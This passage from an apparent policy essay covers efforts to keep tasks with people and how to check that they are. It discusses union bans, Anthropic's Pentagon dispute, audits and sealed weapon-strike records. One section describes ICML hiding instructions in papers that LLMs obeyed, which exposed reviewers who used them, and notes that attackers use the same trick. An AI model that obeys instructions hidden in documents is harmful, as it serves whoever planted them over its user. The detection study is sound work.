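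Officers also found ways around the rules. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that police in Austin and San Francisco had asked neighbouring forces to run face-recognition searches for them. A year later it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of face-recognition cameras for about two years, although the 2022 rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. The councils depended largely on the police to report their own use. Dockworkers are better placed to catch violations, because they work at the terminal and would lose their jobs to the machines.

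### A company that hired people again

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the usual example of a business that regretted automating. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

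Klarna's reversal was partial, since the assistant continued to handle most enquiries. It supports the point that competition can work against automation when customers notice poor service. But Klarna's reason was quality, which would become a weaker reason as the assistant improved, and the company could change its mind again without consulting anyone.

Individual employees have also refused to use AI. *The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026) describes two Americans whose employers excused them that year. David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, cited his beliefs as a Humanist, and Erin Maus, a software engineer, cited hers as a Unitarian Universalist. American law requires employers to accommodate sincere beliefs unless this would cause undue hardship. Both employers agreed, so neither case set a precedent. The exemptions protect the two workers' consciences,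 but their colleagues can still use AI for the same tasks. If AI users become much more productive, employers will find it easier to show that an exemption causes undue hardship.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

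The company gave different reasons for its two limits. It said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, which is a reason to refuse only until it can. On surveillance, it argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, a concern that would remain even if Claude became more reliable.

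The Pentagon argued that the military should not let a supplier restrict lawful operations. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors and none of them would have a veto. He gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but refused to remove the two limits.

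On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic feared the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI (2026) said that it had three red lines, covering mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. It also said that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The two companies' terms differ in ways that make this hard to judge:

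| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most national security work, with listed exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance of Americans |
| Technical check | None, and the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude | OpenAI runs the system in its own cloud setup, with classifiers meant to detect forbidden uses |

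The OpenAI column draws on OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* and Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. The Built In article also reports that OpenAI later amended the contract to exclude intelligence agencies unless they sign a separate contract. OpenAI has a technical check that Anthropic lacked. But its limit on weapons depends on rules the government can change. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control of some weapon, and no law required it, the limit would no longer apply to that weapon. The Intercept (2026) adds that outsiders have no proof that the agreement holds to its red lines.

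Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. On 27 August the California court ruled mostly in the company's favour. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company a fair hearing, and misused a procurement law meant to prevent sabotage. The judge also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, on a designation under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk if it can restrict how its product works, whatever its motives. Anthropic had said it has no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. They also found that the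 Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, although the courts disagree about why the government acted. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

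Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being designated a threat. If the appeals ruling stands, a supplier that refuses may lose business to a rival and also risk a penalty from its customer, so fewer suppliers are likely to refuse.

Anthropic has kept its two limits. They rule out certain uses of Claude, but they don't ensure that people do those tasks instead. Whether a soldier or a machine chooses a target still depends on the Pentagon's policy and on what other suppliers will sell. One supplier's refusal could keep the task with people only if the customer had no good alternative or the other suppliers refused too.

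### AI research

AI laboratories are also automating their own work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work. OpenAI said the same month that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Neither company has publicly reserved a research task for people, and no other large laboratory appears to have done so. The pressure to automate research is unusually strong because a laboratory that does so may improve its models faster and then automate still more. Nothing outside the laboratories enforces restraint either. Researchers have no union contract covering automation, and customers don't see who designed the experiments.

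On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to seek this agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He did not name a task that only people may do, although "always" suggests a refusal in principle. A laboratory could therefore say that it keeps control of an automated research project because a manager can stop it, even if nobody examines most of the work.

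A more specific rule might require a person to decide whether to start training a new model, or whether its safety tests are good enough for release. These decisions are rare compared with running experiments, so reserving them for people would slow a laboratory much less than reserving research as a whole. But the people deciding would rely on reports that AI had written, so they would need enough time and independent information to disagree with those reports.

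### What history adds

Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (2022), and Katja Grace, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), both use older examples of restraint to dispute the idea that people always build a technology once it is possible and useful. Grace's examples include human cloning and geoengineering, which few have pursued despite the possible rewards. These examples show that restraint sometimes happens, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it works.

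Nobody has a complete list of the technologies that people were tempted to build but had reasons to avoid, so we can't tell how often restraint works. If historians found 20 cases of lasting restraint, that would mean restraint usually worked if there were 25 such technologies, but rarely worked if there were 500. Historians looking for restraint will also tend to overlook the failures.

The cases are hard to classify. Some technologies stayed unused because they were expensive or did not work well, which can be mistaken for restraint. Others only seemed unused, as when the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 ban. Real restraint can also be missed, because a laboratory that quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves no record for historians to find. Maas and Grace also mostly discuss whether to develop a technology at all, whereas an office that declines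 to automate has to resist a system it can already buy.

### Where restraint lasted

| Who refused | What others could gain | What enforced the refusal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Coast dockworkers | Cheaper cargo handling, especially on the West Coast | Coast-wide contract, audits, threat of stoppages | Ban on full automation since 2018, renewed to 2030 with more partial automation |
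| Hollywood writers | Cheaper scripts | Contract and threat of a strike | 2023 terms renewed to 2030 |
| Illinois legislature (therapy) | Users who switch to general chatbots | Complaints and fines | Law in force, and at least one provider blocked users in the state |
| City councils | Faster identification of suspects | Mostly reports by the police themselves | New Orleans loosened its ban, and officers in several cities worked around theirs |
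| Klarna, after automating | Lower staff costs | Its own concern about quality | Hired some people again but kept the AI |
| Anthropic | Pentagon contracts | Contract terms, which the Pentagon rejected | OpenAI signed an agreement, and the lawsuits continue |

The first three refusals have lasted so far, and they share three features. Each binds a whole group of competitors, so a port or therapist that complies does not lose business to another that automates. Each also gives somebody outside management the power to act on a violation. In the two labour contracts, those people would lose work to automation, so they have a strong reason to act. Finally, all three refusals are narrow. Ports can install remotely operated yard cranes, and therapists can let AI write their notes, which gives employers and professionals some of the savings and less reason to oppose the remaining limits.

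The weaker refusals lacked at least one of these features. Anthropic bound only itself. The city councils bound their own police, but not the neighbouring forces or private camera networks that could run the same searches. The councils also relied on the police to report violations.

Six cases are far too few to show that these features caused the difference. Even if only 37% of refusals like the first three lasted, all three would survive about one time in twenty, so their survival does not rule out a fairly high failure rate. The evidence is even weaker than this suggests because the cases are not a random sample. They are well known, and five of the six are American. The features also occur together, so the cases cannot show which matters most. A powerful union, for example, may win both a narrow ban and the means to enforce it.

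The refusals are also recent. The dockworkers' ban is eight years old, the writers' terms are three, and the Illinois therapy law is only 16 months old. AI was much less capable when the writers first won their terms, so the studios gave up little for most of that time.

The closest comparison is between dockworkers on the two American coasts. They do similar work and belong to strong unions that can close ports, yet the East Coast union won a ban on robotic terminals and the West Coast union accepted them. The power to strike may have made the East Coast ban possible, but the union also had to choose to use that power to keep the work rather than to gain something else.

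## How could anyone check that a task is still done by people?

A dockworker can see whether a crane has an operator. It is harder to tell whether a loan officer or a language model refused a loan, because the applicant gets the same letter either way. Fines, retaliation between rivals and higher prices for human work all depend on someone being able to find out whether a person did the task.

Checking that a task is still done by people is difficult because the checker must show that AI was not used. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but can hardly prove that no hidden team is working on one. A benefit office that says its caseworkers use no AI has the same problem. It can show an inspector its staff, files and software, but this doesn't rule out caseworkers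 using AI on their own phones.

### Three different claims

When an organisation says that people still do a task, it may be making any of three claims, listed here from the easiest to prove to the hardest:

- **A person signed.** Somebody's name is on the decision. A signature or login record is usually enough to prove this.
- **A person examined the case.** Somebody with the power to change the result read the file and reached a conclusion. An inspector needs evidence of real review, such as how long the person took and what information they had.
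- **No AI was used.** An inspector has to rule out every tool that the person could have consulted.

Showing that a person examined a case is different from showing that no AI was used. A caseworker might ask a chatbot to summarise a file and then read all of it, or might use no AI and decide by tossing a coin without examining the file. An organisation should therefore promise only what its reasons for refusing to automate require. If it wants someone who can answer to the applicant, it needs to show that a person examined the case. If it wants staff to keep their skills, it needs to show that they work without AI at least some of the time.

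### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing and workload figures | That there were too few people to examine every case | What a fully staffed office does with its time |
| Time and access logs | When someone opened a file and which work software they used | Whether they read it, and anything on other devices |
| Supervised or offline workplaces | That people worked without AI while supervised | Work done anywhere else |
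| Interviews about particular decisions | Whether the person knows the case | Whether AI helped them to understand it |
| Tests of outputs | Some careless use of AI | Careful use, and answers too short to test |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that several people know about | Violations by one person or a loyal few |
| Sworn statements | Who is liable if the claim is false | Whether it is false |

Staffing figures are easy to check and can disprove a claim that people still do a task. Suppose an office has ten caseworkers who each spend six hours a day on files, and a file takes 12 minutes to read. Together they can read 300 files a day. If the office decides 900 a day, at least 600 did not get a full reading. Harack and colleagues recommend a similar method for AI agreements, in which inspectors account for computing power, rather than staff time, to see how much could have gone to forbidden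 uses. However, adequate staffing does not prove that people examined the cases, because they may have spent the day on something else.

Financial accounts can add to this evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists financial audits and plausibility checks on an organisation's claims among its supporting methods. An office that cut half its caseworkers and still decides as many cases should have to explain how. An organisation can forge documents, although Baker and colleagues note that this is harder when employees may report it.

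The best evidence that people used no AI comes from having them work in a supervised room without outside connections. Few organisations could work that way all year, but an inspector could ask staff to decide a sample of cases there. If a caseworker who normally finishes 40 files a day finishes 15 in the room, the inspector has reason to ask more questions, though being watched also slows people down. Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often replace technical tools that are not ready yet.

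Interviews can help show that someone examined a case, but they can't show that nobody used AI, since a caseworker who has read a model's explanation can repeat it. An inspector could pick a benefit decision from the day before and ask the caseworker to explain it. Someone who read the applicant's letter can say why her address kept changing, while someone who only approved an AI's label probably can't. Baker and colleagues think employees who agree to lie may struggle to do it convincingly, but they don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

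Checking outputs for signs of AI works least well when the output is very short. A decision on whether to investigate an application, for example, is a single yes or no, which doesn't show whether a person made it. Longer texts offer more to analyse, but even for these, the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, says in its *Human Authored FAQ* that it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated material.

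Whistleblowing requires no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular meetings between staff and inspectors, and say that success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 64% with 50 people but only 6% with three. Baker and colleagues also expect whistleblowing to become less effective as AI replaces staff, because fewer people will be left to notice violations.

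### How many cases should an auditor check?

Suppose a lender has promised that loan officers decide every application, but secretly automates 5% of them. An auditor investigates randomly chosen applications, using logs and interviews, and recognises 80% of the automated decisions among them. Each audit then has a 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% chance of exposing the lender, and a 96% chance of finding nothing. The chance that *n* audits find at least one violation is 1 − 0.96ⁿ. Nine audits give about 31%, just above the 30% that was enough to deter a lender in the earlier example with a penalty of 10. Fifty audits give 87%.

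| Share of decisions automated | Detection with 9 audits | Detection with 50 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 33% |
| 5% | 31% | 87% |
| 20% | 79% | almost 100% |
| 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Random audits therefore usually catch a lender that has automated the whole task but often miss one that automates only occasionally. Occasional automation is a smaller problem, because a lender that automates 1% of its decisions saves much less than one that automates them all. But any applicants in that 1% who were promised a person still don't get one.

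The results depend heavily on how well the auditor recognises automated decisions. If the auditor recognised only 20% of them, fifty audits would give a 39% chance of detection in the 5% case, and it would take about 200 audits to reach 87%. Few organisations know their own auditors' recognition rate. They could estimate it by mixing decisions they know a machine made into the sample and counting how many the auditor finds.

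### When the accused did nothing wrong

The calculation so far assumes the auditor never mistakes a human decision for a machine's. Now suppose the auditor wrongly flags 2% of human decisions and checks 10,000 decisions.

| Share of decisions automated | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 190 | 32% |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 200 | 96% |

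The auditor is equally careful in all three rows. Its flags become less reliable because there are fewer real violations to find, while the number of honest decisions it could wrongly flag hardly changes. So when a rule is working well, most of the regulator's flags will be false.

This also affects deterrence. With a 2% rate of wrong flags, an entirely honest lender has a 64% chance of at least one flag in fifty audits, while a lender that automates 5% of its decisions has a 95% chance. If the regulator fined both at the first flag, cheating would add only about 30 percentage points to the risk of a fine. Honest lenders could then reasonably doubt that complying was worthwhile.

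A flag should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone is punished. Suppose a second, independent check clears 90% of the wrong flags and confirms 90% of the correct ones. In the row where 1% of decisions are automated, 72 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones would remain, so the share of flags that are wrong would fall from 71% to 22%. The second check has to use different evidence, because if both checks wrongly flag people who write plainly, the same people will fail twice.

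*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on checking AI agreements between rival states, raises the same problem. An agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every technical fault as cheating, but the checks deter less if a cheater can pass off any anomaly as a fault. The draft recommends that both sides first learn what typical false alarms look like and agree on how to investigate them.

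### A conference that checked its reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) carried out one of the few large checks of a promise not to use AI. Many of the researchers who review papers for the conference also submit their own. For 2026, ICML had two review policies. Policy A banned reviewers from using large language models (LLMs), and Policy B let them use LLMs to understand papers and polish their reviews. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could require Policy A for their papers only if they were willing to follow it when reviewing others' work.

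Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers' own account, that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A. They nevertheless detected LLM use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed under Policy A to use none. The rate among Policy A reviews must be higher, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use an LLM.

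The organisers hid an instruction in each paper to include two particular phrases in the review. People would not see the instruction, but an LLM would read it. The organisers used this method instead of general detectors of AI-written text. They drew the phrases at random from 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person also inspected every flagged review. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at one in 10,000.

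This check guards well against false accusations but misses many violations. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but that figure covers only reviewers who gave the paper to an LLM and copied out the result. Agarwal and colleagues say that the check was not hard to get around, was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and may have caught only the most careless cases. The 795 reviews are therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the true number is.

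As a penalty, the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, belonging to 398 of the reviewers. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people who had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that a reviewer who breaks the LLM policy may lose every paper on which they are an author. This gives reviewers a strong reason to comply, but it also punishes co-authors who may not have known about the violation.

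Agarwal and colleagues showed that someone used an LLM, which refutes the claim that no AI was used. They did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Some flagged reviewers may still have read the paper closely, and some who passed the check may have barely read it.

A benefit office would find the method hard to copy because it depends on controlling the documents that people work from and on AI systems obeying instructions hidden in them. Developers have good reason to stop their systems from doing that, since attackers also hide instructions in documents. Another machine-learning conference, ICLR, chose instead to let authors and reviewers use LLMs in 2026 if they disclose it. Honest users then have nothing to hide, but the organisers still have to find those who don't disclose.

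### A promise printed on a book

The Authors Guild relies on promises from writers instead of tests. Since January 2025 it has licensed a "Human Authored" mark that writers can print on their books. To use it, an author proves their identity, registers the title and signs an agreement that the text contains no more than a minimal amount of AI-generated material. Every co-author has to sign too. The mark is free for members and costs others $10 a title.

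Like any organisation that makes this promise, the Guild had to decide what counts as using AI. It accepts high-level brainstorming and spelling and grammar tools that change single words, but not having AI rewrite whole sentences. Using AI to develop characters and plot goes against the spirit of the mark, even if none of the AI's words appear in the book.

The Authors Guild's *AG Launches Human Authored Certification to Preserve Authenticity in Literature* promised "a verifiable chain of trust" and a database where anyone could verify a book's human origins. Readers can use it to confirm that a named person registered the book and accepted liability for the claim, but the Guild does not examine the manuscript. It relies on monitoring and on reports from the public, and can sue for breach of the licence or misuse of the mark. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* quotes the organiser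 of another human-authorship label as saying, "I cannot control if people lie".

The Guild objects to calling this merely an honour system. Authors already promise publishers that their work is original, and publishers rely on the author's liability instead of checking each claim. The comparison is fair, but people can often prove plagiarism by finding the earlier text, whereas a reader who suspects that a novel came from a language model usually has nothing to compare it with.

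The Guild also says that the risks of misusing the mark will "most certainly" outweigh any benefit. Suppose the mark would bring a dishonest author an extra $500 in sales, with a 1% chance that anyone proves the fraud. Damages and other losses would have to be at least $50,000 to cancel the expected profit. The Guild may be able to win that much, but no one knows the chance of discovery. The mark probably does more to deter established writers, who have a reputation to lose, than people who publish under a new name each month. The identity checks and a yearly limit on new titles are meant to make misuse harder for the second group.

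### Sealed records of weapon strikes

Checking is even harder when the organisation is an army. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that nuclear inspectors depend on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No instrument can distinguish a human decision from a machine's in this way.

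Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way around the problem for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who favour a ban. They considered it "virtually impossible" to prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, since adding one might only take a software update. They therefore wanted each state to be able to prove, after a strike, that a person had ordered it. The process would work like this:

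1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave, and a video that includes the operator's hands on the controls. Physical keys identify the operator and the commander responsible.
2. A device whose design is open to everyone calculates a short code, called a hash, from the record and stores it with the time. If anyone later changes even one bit of the record, the code will no longer match.
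3. The station sends the code to the weapon, where a second device stores it and notes when the weapon fired. The command must have come before the shot.
4. The state keeps the record itself. International inspectors periodically collect the codes, which reveal nothing about the strike.
5. If there is good reason to suspect that a weapon acted alone, inspectors ask for the record of that strike and check it against the code.

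Under this scheme, the state produces evidence that a person made the decision, so it doesn't have to prove that no machine did. The record could also show how well the person examined the target, for example that a drone's operator had seen one small image and had ten seconds to decide. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge the attack without relying on a machine's assessment, so this strike would break their rules even though the operator approved it.

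In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that sealed records of human commands would be a sufficient deterrent when combined with inspections and national intelligence. They concede that it is difficult to prove which person gave a command. The code that seals a record also shows only that nobody has changed it since, so inspectors must still make sure that the recording was genuine and that every remotely operated weapon is registered. Their argument seems plausible for weapons that armies use often. But sealed records would be little help with the promise by Presidents Biden and Xi to keep human control over nuclear weapons, because an inquiry after a launch would come too late.

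Harack and colleagues find that the proposal needs no speculative technology. They think the main obstacle is political, because anyone who examines an opened record will learn about the state's equipment and operations. A state might agree to have its records opened after several years, but its rivals might trust the system less because of the delay. They rate the ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today, and expect it to be only "limited" after five years of serious work.

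The UN talks have moved slowly on this point. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the latest draft had dropped a requirement for a weapon's effects to be "traceable" and explainable to the people responsible for using it. By September, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), the draft recognised the need for human control and judgment, including oversight by a "responsible chain of command". A government could agree to that without keeping any record an outsider could check.

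### What checks on AI agreements could add

Researchers who study agreements on AI between states have mostly considered how to check computers rather than people. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a system in which devices in a data centre would seal a record of the data going in and out, much as Gubrud and Altmann would seal the record of a strike. The owner would keep the data, and inspectors could later have random samples analysed in a secure facility on the site. According to a related document, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, this could show whether only approved models had run and whether anyone had used them for forbidden purposes.

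Inspectors could in principle look for signs that a model had decided asylum claims, but they would often struggle to tell, because a request to summarise a refugee's letter might come from the official deciding the case or from the refugee's lawyer. The draft acknowledges that the purpose of a computation is hard to define for a program. It does not address data centres that inspectors don't know about.

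Scale is a bigger limitation. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. A city's fraud model needs a tiny fraction of that, and they say a small use could fall within their proposed sensors' margin of error. They think security features built into chips, or devices that intercept data between chips, might eventually make it possible to check smaller uses of the most advanced models. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research meeting, reports that chips can already prove which model and code they ran if everyone trusts the manufacturer, but that this is not yet practical for the largest models.

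Such proof would help an organisation that admits to using AI show that it used an approved model. A bank could not use it to show that its loan officers used no AI, because a record of what ran on one computer does not cover the others. Inspectors would also have to account for every other computer the staff could reach, which might be possible in a sealed military facility but not in an ordinary office.

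### What checking costs

Most evidence about how people work comes from watching them. Keystroke logs and cameras over desks might prove that a caseworker reads every file, but few people would want to work under that surveillance. Employers could also use the logs to set speed targets, which would discourage the careful reading the logs were meant to prove. And a detailed record of how experienced staff decide cases is what a vendor would need to train a model to replace them.

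An office can limit the harm by borrowing from the weapons proposal. It could seal its logs, let an outside auditor open only those for randomly chosen cases, delete the rest after a fixed period, and forbid managers from using any of the logs to assess performance. Staff would probably accept this more readily if they or their union helped choose the auditor. The auditor would still read some applicants' private files, so the office would have to protect those too.

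Armies have a stronger reason for secrecy. Harack and colleagues note that almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. They also recall that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his regime protected itself. A refusal to open records is therefore weak evidence of cheating, which makes it harder to decide how to respond.

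Small organisations need a larger share of their decisions audited, because the number of audits needed hardly depends on the number of cases. To have an 87% chance of catching a lender that automates 5% of its decisions, an auditor needs to check about 50 cases if the lender decides 100,000 a year, and about 40 if it decides only 100. That is 0.05% of the large lender's decisions and 40% of the small one's. A sworn statement costs the person who signs it much less, but somebody still has to pay for enforcement, which the Authors Guild says can easily run into six figures.

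A regulator could instead audit small lenders as a group by drawing 50 decisions at random from all of them. That would give a reasonable idea of whether violations are common. It would rarely catch any particular violator, so the penalty would have to be much larger, and the regulator would need to be very sure that it had not accused an honest lender.
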